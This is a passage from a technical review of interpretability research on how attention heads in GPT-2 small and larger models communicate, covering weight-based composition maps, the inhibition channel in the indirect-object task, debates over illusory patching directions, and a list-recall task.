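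In a pair below chance, the earlier head's write directions are closer to perpendicular to the later head's read directions than random directions would be, so the later head picks up less of the earlier head's output. Wang calls such pairs "avoidant". Avoidance is different from inhibition, because an inhibition head has to write in directions that a mover head's query reads in order to lower the mover's attention.

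Value composition has more pairs below chance than above in all seven models. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues, who found value composition insignificant in their small attention-only model. Wang has no explanation for the pattern. A few useful links can still exist where coupling is mostly weak, as the path from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads shows.

In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 to 6 tend to couple with heads in the next one to three layers. Heads in layers 7 to 11 mostly couple weakly with one another when the three kinds of composition are pooled. The links from inhibition heads to mover heads are in these later layers, so they are exceptions to this pattern.

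The Pythia figures for key and query composition come from a formula that leaves out the rotation from rotary embeddings, so they reflect only the QK matrix that applies when a token attends to itself.

In the map, MLP neurons also connect to each other much more than expected by chance. Of the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, 140,927 have a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value, compared with about 14 expected for random directions. On ordinary text, the activations of the most strongly aligned pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is some evidence that the model uses these connections, although two neurons can also be active together because they respond to the same thing.

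### From scores to edges

Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 47% of head pairs in GPT-2 small are above chance. Drawing a line for each of them would give an unreadable map, so Wang looked for pairs that stand out from other trained pairs of the same kind. Each pair competes only with pairs that have the same type of composition and the same number of layers between the two heads. Its score is

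$$z_e = \frac{C_e - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the group's scores from their median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would work badly here, since the strongest links inflate them. Using them removed 61% of the edges.

The last step limits false positives. The procedure converts each score to a p-value, sorts the *m* p-values within a type of composition from smallest to largest, and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*. It then keeps the pairs with the first *k* p-values. This should hold the expected share of false edges to 5% if real connections are rare enough that the middle scores for each type come from ordinary pairs.

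GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can compose in three ways, which gives 28,512 candidate edges. The procedure kept 1,051 of them, or 3.7%. About 6% of pairs one layer apart have at least one edge, compared with 11% to 14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. Wang takes this as a sign that heads communicate over long distances. However, the procedure compares distant pairs only with other distant pairs, so their higher rate of edges doesn't mean that their couplings are stronger.

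### Communities of heads

Wang grouped the heads by linking any two that shared at least one edge and running the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with more internal links than expected by chance. It sorted 133 of the 144 heads into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. Each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers. The algorithm depends partly on a random starting point, and the groupings were similar but not identical across ten runs.

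The 30-head community contains all five heads that behave most like induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10). Mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 were grouped with them in all ten runs, but mover head 10.0 never was. The map's figure also marks the inhibition heads, but Wang doesn't discuss which communities they belong to or test their role. So the map is not yet much help in understanding the pathway that stops the model from copying a name.

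The map, which scores whole heads, does help with the link from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, where the component analysis found no clear channel. In the map, 4.11 has the strongest key composition with each of the five induction heads. This fits a signal spread over many directions. If so, whole-head scores suit this kind of signal, and component scores suit the narrow signals from the inhibition heads.

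### Freezing a community

Wang tested the 30-head community on in-context copying. Each prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat of them. The model can't predict the first block, but it can copy the second. The difference in average loss between the two blocks therefore measures copying, and in GPT-2 small it was 12.40 nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). The test froze each head's output at its average and recorded how much of that difference disappeared:

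| Heads frozen | Number | Copying removed | Median for matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Everything except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Each random set had the same number of heads in each layer as the set it was compared with. Freezing the whole community raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the damage extended beyond copying.

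Head 4.11 removes 1.9% on its own and the other 24 heads remove 13.5%, but all 25 together remove 72.9%, far more than the sum of the separate effects. The other heads evidently make up for the loss of 4.11, and 4.11 makes up for the loss of the others. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* found similar redundancy in a small model.

The comparison with the five induction heads makes the map look somewhat better than it is. Five is an arbitrary cutoff, and heads further down the list may also do some induction. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, freezing the top five removed less than 5% of copying. Wang did not run the stricter test of comparing the community with the 30 heads that rank highest on induction behavior.

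The result also held in GPT-2 medium, where freezing a 47-head community removed 93.4% of copying and freezing random sets removed 2.0%. The result is harder to interpret in larger models because the communities are so big. In Pythia-2.8B, the community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Freezing it removed 97.1% of copying, compared with 2.9% for random sets of the same size drawn from outside it. In GPT-Neo, freezing random sets reduced copying almost as much as freezing the community, and Wang treats that model as a caveat, not as evidence.

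### A two-dimensional subspace for copying

The same scores can show which directions of the residual stream the whole model shares. For any direction, Wang added up its squared coupling with every head's query, key, value and output matrices and with the token and scoring matrices (plus the position matrix in the GPT-2 models), and took the ten directions with the highest totals. From these, Wang picked the two that align most with position relative to token identity, reasoning that induction depends on positions. Pythia has no position matrix, so for those models the choice also depends on position information from activations on random tokens, not on weights alone.

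The test deletes the two directions from the stream before every layer and before the final scoring step. The table compares this with deleting the two directions along which the middle layer's activations vary most (activation PCA, a standard choice). The second number in each cell is the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | The map's two directions | Activation PCA |
|---|---|---|
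| GPT-2 small | 92.3% of copying, +1.6 | 87.4% of copying, +7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of copying in these models. The map's directions are clearly important, but the loss figures make it doubtful that they are specific to copying. A rise of 1.3 nats, the smallest in the table, cuts the typical probability of the correct next token to about a quarter of what it was. A rise of 9.7 nats divides it by about 16,000. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models are close to useless on any text after the deletion and would be expected to stop copying.

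The results are better in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, where removing the map's directions eliminates most copying and does much less damage than removing those found by activation PCA. But in GPT-2 small, freezing the 30-head community removed slightly more copying than removing the map's directions, and did a third as much damage on ordinary text. Some general damage is expected because the method starts from the directions that the most heads read and write. It therefore finds a shared resource that copying depends on, but these results don't show whether that resource is specifically a channel for copying.

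### Ranking heads by the subspaces they share

An earlier weight-based ranking takes the opposite view of gains. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score gives too much weight to each head's strongest directions. Their score ignores gains and measures only how much two subspaces overlap. It finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. The sum of the squared cosines is the projection kernel:

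$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The score is 64 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's stream would score about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Two that shared exactly one direction and were otherwise unrelated would score about 6.2. A shared direction counts fully even when the head writes along it only weakly.

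Wang keeps the gains because a head can read a key direction that no query direction ever matches. Such a direction doesn't affect attention, but a score computed from the key matrix alone counts it like any other. The projection kernel can therefore count directions that the heads hardly use, while the composition score can miss weak signals that matter. The projection kernel has a practical advantage for models with rotary embeddings, because the rotation happens after a head has read the stream and so doesn't change which directions the head reads.

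Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small and examined the top 20 for each type of composition. The top pairs for query composition include links from inhibition head 8.10 to mover head 9.6 and to backup heads 10.1 and 10.6, and those for key composition include links from previous-token heads to induction heads. Head 4.7 appears as a hub because it reads where many earlier heads write and writes where many later heads read. The researchers could not say what this head adds, since it attends mostly to its own position and information persists in the stream anyway.

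They also checked how often heads with known roles, such as mover or induction heads, appear near the top of the ranking. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A quarter of the heads have a known role, so a random ranking should score roughly 0.25, barely below the composition score. The projection kernel also scored higher than the composition score in BLOOM-560M (0.268 versus 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B (0.251 versus 0.190). A weakness of this test is that a ranking scores well for placing known heads near the top whether or not the two heads in a pair work together.

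### Possible connections and connections in use

Both rankings describe which connections the weights make possible. The weights show that 9.6 can read 8.10's output into its query, but not that 8.10 writes at the last position of an IOI prompt or that its signal lowers 9.6's attention to the repeated name. Wang lists this as the map's first limitation. Measuring which connections the model actually uses requires activations. For example, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional features in particular tokens that cause a head to attend to them.

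Some connections the model uses are also hard to see in the weights. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranked the earlier heads that feed each head in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, with a sample of 100. Inhibition heads always appeared among the contributors to a mover head's query, with a median rank of 1, which agrees with both patching and the weights. Among the contributors to an inhibition head's keys, induction heads appeared 93% of the time and duplicate-token heads 91%. The projection kernel scores these last two links too low to reach the top 30.

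However, a connection can carry a signal on every prompt without helping the model identify which name to avoid. Duplicate-token heads write at every position, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* found the same pattern on prompts in which no name repeats. To show that the signal does help, a researcher has to change it and see whether the prediction changes.

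## Intervention experiments: testing whether a channel does what it seems to

Merullo and colleagues changed the inhibition channel in GPT-2 small in several ways and measured the effect on mover head 9.9. Their main measure was the head's inhibition score, which is its attention to the correct name (IO) minus its attention to the repeated name (S1). The score is 1 if all the head's attention goes to IO and −1 if it all goes to S1.

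### Removing one component

The simplest test removes one component from an inhibition head. The researchers set that component's gain to zero, left the other 63 unchanged, and split the edited OV matrix back into output and value matrices so the model could run.

Removing the component of an inhibition head that composes most strongly with head 9.9 usually lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, but doing this to head 7.3 had little effect. Head 7.3 also helped least when Wang and colleagues restored the inhibition heads one at a time.

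The drop was only 7 to 14%, but the other three inhibition heads were still sending their signals. In the reverse experiment, the researchers kept only the top component of each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so one component out of 64 in each head preserved a little under half of the effect. When they instead kept the component with the largest gain in each head, the score was only 0.04. The channel therefore carries a large part of the inhibition signal, but the heads' other components matter too.

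### Setting the signal by hand

Since a component's output always lies on one line, its whole message at a given position is a single number. Merullo and colleagues tested what that number means by replacing the entire output of head 8.10 with

$$\alpha\,u$$

where *u* is the output direction of component 8.10.1 and $\alpha$ is a number they chose. The replacement ignores the prompt, so nothing about the names can reach head 9.9 through head 8.10. They used 200 IOI prompts, half with IO as the first name and half with the repeated name first.

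A negative $\alpha$ turned head 9.9 away from whichever name came first, so it raised the inhibition score when the repeated name came first and lowered it when IO came first. For example, the same negative $\alpha$ turns the head away from "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and away from "John" if the sentence opens with "When John and Mary". A positive $\alpha$ turned the head away from the second name. Random heads and components with other functions, such as 8.3.0, did not have this effect.

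This agrees with Wang and colleagues, who found that the position signal matters more than the token signal. It also shows that one number can carry the position signal. In normal runs, activations along an inhibition component are positive or negative depending on which name comes first, so the component seems to have the same meaning without intervention. Experiments on longer lists show that scaling one component is no longer enough when there are more than two items to choose from.

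### Adding the duplicate-token signal

The researchers ran a similar test one step earlier in the circuit, on the plane where duplicate-token head 3.0 writes. They added a vector in this plane to the residual stream at IO or S1, just before the inhibition heads. Adding or removing the duplicate signal at one of these names changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

In a normal run, head 3.0 can't mark either of these names as a repeat, because a head attends only to its own and earlier positions, and neither name has appeared before. The mark normally appears at S2. The experiment therefore shows that later heads respond to the mark even in an unusual position, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's normal behavior depends on the mark.

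### How a patch can create its own pathway

These experiments all change the model along a chosen direction and check whether its behavior changes as expected. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the behavior can change as expected even if the model never uses that direction for the purpose in question.

Their argument concerns patching along a single direction. Let *b* be the activation in the run that the researcher wants to change, *a* the activation from another prompt, and *v* a direction of length 1. The patch gives *b* the same component along *v* that *a* has and leaves everything else as it was:

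$$b' = b + (v\cdot a - v\cdot b)\,v$$

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first tracks a concept, with a value of −1 if the repeated name comes first and 1 if it comes second, but no later part of the model reads it. The second is always 0 on real prompts, but the model's output would change if it took another value. With $b = (-1, 0)$ and $a = (1, 0)$, the possible patches give:

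| What the researcher patches | New activation | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

For the diagonal, $v\cdot a = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $v\cdot b = -1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0). The output changes as if the model stored the concept along the diagonal, even though replacing the whole activation has no effect.

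Makelov and colleagues call the first direction "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant". Another way to explain the effect is that the patch breaks a cancellation. The activation (−1, 0) is the sum of (−0.5, −0.5), which lies along the diagonal, and (−0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to it. The second coordinates of these parts normally cancel, but the patch changes only one part.

This is likely to happen in the hidden layer of an MLP. In GPT-2 small, that layer has 3,072 neurons, but the MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity have no effect on the output. Many of them still vary with the contents of the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find an illusory direction in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the stream.

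### Two measures of a successful patch

To test this on IOI, they patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. A successful patch should make the model prefer the repeated name. They used two measures:

- **Fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD)** is the share of the model's preference for IO that the patch removes, averaged over prompts.
- **Interchange accuracy** is the share of patched runs in which the model's top prediction is the repeated name.

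For one prompt, the first measure is

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}$$

If a patch lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.75, FLDD is 50%. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit. A negative value means the patch increased the logit difference in favor of the right name.

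Interchange accuracy counts only complete reversals, so it can differ widely from FLDD. Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because several heads usually carry a signal together, and patching one may shift the prediction substantially without reversing it.

### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. They applied it at the last position to the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP, which the IOI circuit does not need, and to the residual stream after layer 8. Both places lie between the inhibition heads and the mover heads. They also computed a direction without training on the model's output, by finding the change to the stream that would most shift the mover heads' attention from one name to the other. The test prompts used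 names, objects and a sentence template that did not appear in training.

| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part mover heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
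| Direction from the mover heads' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the example. Patching it removes almost half of the model's preference, but patching the entire layer removes none. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminates most of the effect. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and trained a new direction, which had an even larger effect. The patch's effect thus depends less on what this MLP has learned than on its position between the two groups of heads.

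The trained direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction from the mover heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Makelov and colleagues also found that only the inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the trained direction depending on the order of the names, which independently supports the inhibition channel.

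They found the same illusion when testing factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole layer. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which carries all communication between layers, and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the output.

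### How the inhibition channel scores

Merullo and colleagues responded to this concern by patching the inhibition channel between minimally different IOI prompts. They obtained an FLDD of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. For comparison, they cited a baseline from Makelov and colleagues (−8% and 0%) and a single vector optimized for the task (111.5% and 45.1%). They concluded that the channel is a primary mechanism for choosing the name.

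The baseline is weak because it comes from patching an MLP layer that the circuit doesn't use. The stronger result comes from the mover heads' attention rather than from training on the output, and the trained direction in the stream did much better still (140.7% and 74.8%). Some of that difference is expected, because a direction in the stream can include the signals of all the inhibition heads and anything else written to the stream.

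The whole outputs of the inhibition heads are a closer comparison. When Wang and colleagues inverted only the position signal in these outputs, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −0.99, an FLDD of about 128%. The channel's FLDD of 97.5% is roughly three quarters of that, though the two studies used different prompts.

The patch almost erases the model's average preference (97.5%) but reverses only about a third of its answers (35%). For example, if the FLDD on three prompts is 60%, 80% and 150%, the average is about 97%, but the preferred name changes only on the third prompt. Interchange accuracy can also undercount reversals, because it doesn't count one if a third word has the highest score. On the prompts Makelov and colleagues used, GPT-2 small ranked IO above the repeated name about 99% of the time, but IO was its top prediction only about 91% of the time.

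An average of 35% also doesn't show which prompts changed. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose testing pairs of inputs in both directions and grouping the inputs that can exchange activations successfully. They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a direction that seemed to represent the answer, with an interchange accuracy of 78%. The direction worked mainly on inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer was C. A similar analysis of the inhibition channel could show whether the patch fails on particular names or sentences.

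The two scores alone can't rule out an illusion, since a misleading direction can also have a substantial FLDD. Comparing the effect of patching the channel with the effect of patching the whole heads gives stronger evidence. If a component of an inhibition head were illusory, the head's other components would normally have to cancel what it writes, as in the two-coordinate example, and patching the heads' entire outputs would do little. Wang and colleagues found that patching the entire outputs reverses the model's preference, so the inhibition channel passes this test, unlike the MLP direction.

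### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, dispute that these directions are illusions. Their 2024 paper, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argues that a real representation will often extend into dimensions that later layers ignore, because activations vary with the input and that variation need not stay within the dimensions the next layer reads. On this view, a direction can be real even if patching it has less effect once the disconnected part is removed.

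Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. It turns a number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is again *x*. The third value clearly carries the signal, and patching it from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 correctly changes the output to 5. They then removed the part of the third value's direction that doesn't affect the output, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector changed the output to only 1.8, so the test would reject a direction that everyone agrees is real.

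This calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1, and after rescaling to that length, the same patch gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but here it makes it smaller. The rescaled test doesn't separate real from illusory directions in this network either, because the output depends on only one line, and removing the ignored part of any direction leaves that same line.

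Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction the natural one. Their argument therefore relies on treating MLPs and attention heads as separate units with different functions. They also consider it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating heads contains strong signals that happen to cancel.

Wu and colleagues also criticize FLDD because it can be large when the model's behavior hardly changes. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 has an FLDD of about 50%. This matters less on IOI, where the model starts out strongly preferring the right name. A 50% decrease from a logit difference of 3.5 lowers the odds in favor of that name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. Wu and colleagues interpret the MLP direction's interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, so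 both sides agree that the direction poorly explains how the model solves the task.

In experiments on GPT-2 small, a direction trained in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an interchange accuracy of about 70%. A direction trained in the combined output of the layer 8 attention heads reached about 48%. A direction trained on heads 8.6 and 8.10 together stayed below 20%, and directions trained on any single head reached 0%.

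This seems to conflict with the finding that scaling component 8.10.1 alone can switch which name head 9.9 avoids. However, that experiment measured attention instead of the final prediction. Its researchers could also choose the size of the vector, whereas Wu and colleagues only exchanged values that the model produces on real prompts. The two results are compatible if head 8.10 writes in a direction that can control head 9.9 but normally contributes only part of the signal.

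### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to directions that the model does use. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, and a steering direction changes the output. A search method can join the two into one apparent feature, which the paper calls a parasite feature, even if the model uses them for unrelated purposes. The illusion described by Makelov and colleagues is a special case in which the discriminative direction has no effect on the output.

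For example, a language model may represent the gender of a sentence's subject and, separately, whether the verb should be singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues trained an intervention on Pythia 1B to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The intervention worked, even though English has no such rule.

They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart. The map must turn differences along the discriminative direction into shifts along the steering direction, multiplied by some factor *k*. Say the groups differ by at least *D* and vary internally by at most *r*. Let *M* be the largest shift needed to change an output, and *g* the smallest shift that could change one by accident. The map needs

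$$kD > M \qquad \text{and} \qquad kr < g$$

so that swapping between groups changes the output and swapping within a group does not. A suitable *k* exists if $M/D < g/r$. For instance, if *D* = 2, *r* = 0.2, *M* = 4 and *g* = 1, any factor between 2 and 5 works. Nothing in this condition requires the model to connect the two directions itself.

The theorem covers any invertible linear map. The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions, which is slightly more flexible than the rotations in standard DAS. Rotations alone had some effect but did not align the features consistently. A version of the theorem also holds for rotations, under stricter conditions.

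The second task shows how a parasite feature could mislead a researcher. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it could plausibly store whether the last digits produce a carry. The researchers found an intervention that seemed to control this. Inserting a signal from 18 + 11, which has no carry, was supposed to make the model answer 81 instead of 91. But when they moved prompts around the two-dimensional space, the direction that separated carry from no-carry prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their own answers.

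Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions from Llama's residual stream. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions instead left it at 99.1% on average. The model evidently adds almost as well without the two dimensions, although other components might have compensated.

The inhibition channel does better on this kind of test, since removing its components weakens head 9.9's preference for the correct name. Merullo and colleagues also took its directions from the weights instead of training them to produce a particular output, so no search could have joined two unrelated directions. However, a singular vector can still mix several functions of a head.

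## Behavioural tests: recalling the missing item from a list

The intervention experiments used prompts with two names, so the inhibition channel only had to indicate one of two positions. To test what happens with more candidates, Merullo and colleagues designed the Laundry List task, in which GPT-2 small has to supply the one item left out when a list is repeated.

### The task and the model's errors

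A prompt lists *N* objects to buy, then names *N* − 1 of them in a shuffled order, and the model must predict the remaining one. For example, in "Today, I will buy a mug, a banana, a leash and a pencil. First, I will get the leash, the mug, the pencil, and then the", the right answer is "banana". With two objects, the task would have the same structure as IOI.

Shuffling and rewording the second list makes the task hard to solve with induction heads alone, because the order has changed.

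The researchers generated 250 prompts for each list length *N* from 3 to 20, using 22 everyday objects and a few different sentence openings. They counted an answer as correct if the missing object scored higher than every other object on the list, so random choice among the objects would succeed on 1/*N* of prompts. GPT-2 small succeeded on 64% of prompts with three objects, compared with 33% for random choice, and on about 51% with four, compared with 25%. Its accuracy fell further as the lists got longer.

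The model also tends to answer with the last object in the first list, even when that object isn't the missing one. In one of the study's examples, the first list ends with a textbook and the second sentence names everything except a plate, but the model answers "textbook". If the missing object is last, the same habit produces the correct answer.

The inhibition heads were highly active when the model had to name the final object, and they attended to all the repeated objects, as the account of IOI predicts. The model could therefore fail this task even when these heads attend to the repetitions, because of a problem in how their signals combine or in how the mover heads use them.

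### Why one number cannot select a middle item

In the two-name experiments, scaling a single inhibition component could shift mover head 9.9's attention away from either name. With three or more objects, scaling the component could shift attention to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. The middle objects seemed to correspond to a single point in the range of scaling values.

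A simplified example shows why a line is so restrictive. Suppose head 9.9 starts with equal attention scores for three objects. As before, the experimenter makes an inhibition head write $\alpha u$ at the last position. This changes each object's score by $\alpha$ times a constant that depends on the object's key. Let the constants be −1 for the first object, 0 for the second and 1 for the third:

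| Signal | Change to first | Change to second | Change to third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 2$ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| $\alpha = -2$ | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The middle object never has the highest score for any value of $\alpha$. A second component, with its own number $\beta$, affects only the middle object's score. Setting $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2$ changes the scores by 0, 2 and 0, and the head attends mostly to the middle object.

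More generally, if each object is a point whose coordinates are its responses to the components, the selectable objects are the corners of the shape that the points form. A line segment has only two corners, however many points lie on it, but a polygon in a plane can have a corner for every object. The signals that select a given corner form a wedge. If *N* points are evenly spaced around a circle, each wedge is 360/*N* degrees wide, or 120 degrees for three objects and 36 degrees for ten. Extra dimensions allow more objects to be selected, but the signal must be more precise as the list grows.

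Real prompts are more complicated because the starting scores differ and later components also respond to the change. The example still matches the pattern the researchers found when they varied several components together.

### Mapping a three-dimensional index

Merullo and colleagues varied three inhibition components at once. They used one from each inhibition head except 7.3, whose component had the least effect on IOI.

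The paper is inconsistent about which three components these were. Its text lists 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, which would mean two components from head 8.6 and none from head 8.10. But its plots show 8.6.10 as a control and 8.10.1 as the inhibition component of head 8.10, so the third component was almost certainly 8.10.1.

The researchers set each component to every value from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, which gives 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 combinations. For each combination, they ran all 250 prompts of a given list length and recorded which list position received the most attention from head 9.9 on average. Each list length required about 2.3 million runs, which took around 12 hours on a single graphics card. They plotted the results as a three-dimensional map, with each point colored by the list position that received the most attention.

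For short lists, the maps divide into clear regions. One selects the first object, another selects the last, and each object between them has a wedge. Adding an object to the list adds another wedge. The regions depend on an object's position in the list, not on which object it is, so the three components work as a positional index.

As lists grow, the wedges for the middle objects become narrower, and they begin to break up at around nine or ten objects, though irregular patches also appear in the map for eight. Judging by the plots' legends, no combination on the grid selected the seventh of ten objects, and none selected the tenth, thirteenth or fifteenth of twenty. The other 17 positions in the list of twenty were each selected somewhere on the grid, though often only in small areas.

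The researchers call this a limit on the channel's capacity, but the exact point where it sets in depends partly on the experiment. They note that their range of values may not be the best one, and a wedge narrower than the grid spacing would appear as a few scattered points even if it were intact. The map also covers only three components of the channel, which has at least one more, in head 7.3. This map breaks up at nine or ten objects, but the limit of the whole mechanism could be somewhat different.

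### Setting the index to the right answer

If the model's errors come from sending the wrong signal, correcting the signal should raise accuracy. Merullo and colleagues chose a region of the map based on the missing object's position and set the three components to values from that region. When the missing object was second in the list, for example, they used values that make head 9.9 attend to the second object.

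Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. In general, the modified model did about as well on *N* objects as the original did on *N*/2. The gains shrank for the longest lists, as one would expect if the regions for different positions were becoming hard to separate.

Choosing the correct region for a new prompt requires knowing the position of the right answer, which the model is supposed to work out, so the intervention doesn't repair the model. It does show that the channel can represent more positions than the model normally selects, and that setting the channel from outside changes the prediction accordingly.

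The researchers believe that longer lists hurt the model for two reasons: it can't move through the space well enough by itself, and the regions become too small. The first reason has to account for the errors on short lists, because accuracy was already down to about 51% at four objects, where the map still has large, clean regions. Small regions can explain only part of the decline on lists of about nine or more. The study does not report where the model's own signals fall on the map, which would show more directly whether they land in the wrong region.

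Inhibition heads may aim poorly on long lists because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. With eight objects, an inhibition head has seven repeated items to attend to, so each gets a seventh of its attention on average. The head combines what it reads from those items into one number along its main component. In an IOI prompt, it reads mostly from a single repeated name. The signal would therefore be much less distinct for a long list, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

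Even when given the right position, the model failed on 14% of the three-object prompts. The researchers built the map from one mover head's average attention, so a setting that works on average can fail on a given prompt. Other heads also affect the answer. The researchers mapped the regions on the entire dataset, so the accuracy test probably reused the same prompts. A test on new objects and new sentence templates would better show how well the map generalizes.

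### Inhibition heads in ordinary text

Synthetic shopping lists are unusual text, so Merullo and colleagues also looked at where the inhibition heads attend strongly in OpenWebText. The heads were mainly active in lists and other places where the next word should not repeat an earlier one. In comma-separated lists, they attend from a comma or an "and" to the earlier items. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, the next item should be something other than those two chemicals.

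This is the same situation as in IOI and the Laundry List. Lists are common in web text, and copying an earlier item is usually a mistake, which may be why a model trained to predict that text would learn such heads.

The evidence consists of selected examples, with no count of how often the heads do this. Some of the excerpts for head 7.9 are lists, such as the members of an Olympic team, but others are ordinary phrases such as "who cares". The researchers also did not test whether removing the heads increases repetition on web text. A head that prevents repetition should attend to earlier items, but a head that tracks how far a list has progressed could do so too.

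### The same task in larger models

Merullo and colleagues also ran the Laundry List task on OPT and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, compared with about a hundred million in GPT-2 small. Accuracy still fell as the lists got longer, but more slowly than in GPT-2 small. Pythia-6.9B did well up to about ten objects.

The researchers did not look inside the larger models and leave open whether the problem persists at every scale. A larger model could have a channel with more dimensions, in which each position takes up more room, or it could solve the task differently. Studies of how newer models find items in a list give some indication of the alternatives, although the models in those studies had to find a specified item, not the one left out.

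### Finding an item by its position

Many such studies concern binding, or keeping track of which items in a text belong together. If a text says that Ruth owns a cat and Omar owns a dog, a model has to bind each owner to the right animal before it can answer questions about them. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that models do this with matching internal labels called binding IDs. Later studies found evidence that models look up the position of the relevant pair and read the answer from there.

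Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this positional account holds for longer lists. They studied nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and gave them up to 20 groups of bound items. They compared three possible ways of retrieving an item:

- **Positional:** the model finds the place of the relevant group in the list, such as "second", and takes the answer from there.
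- **Lexical:** the model uses the word in the question, such as "Ruth", and takes the item bound to it.
- **Reflexive:** the model has already picked up a pointer to the answer itself, and follows it back to that word.

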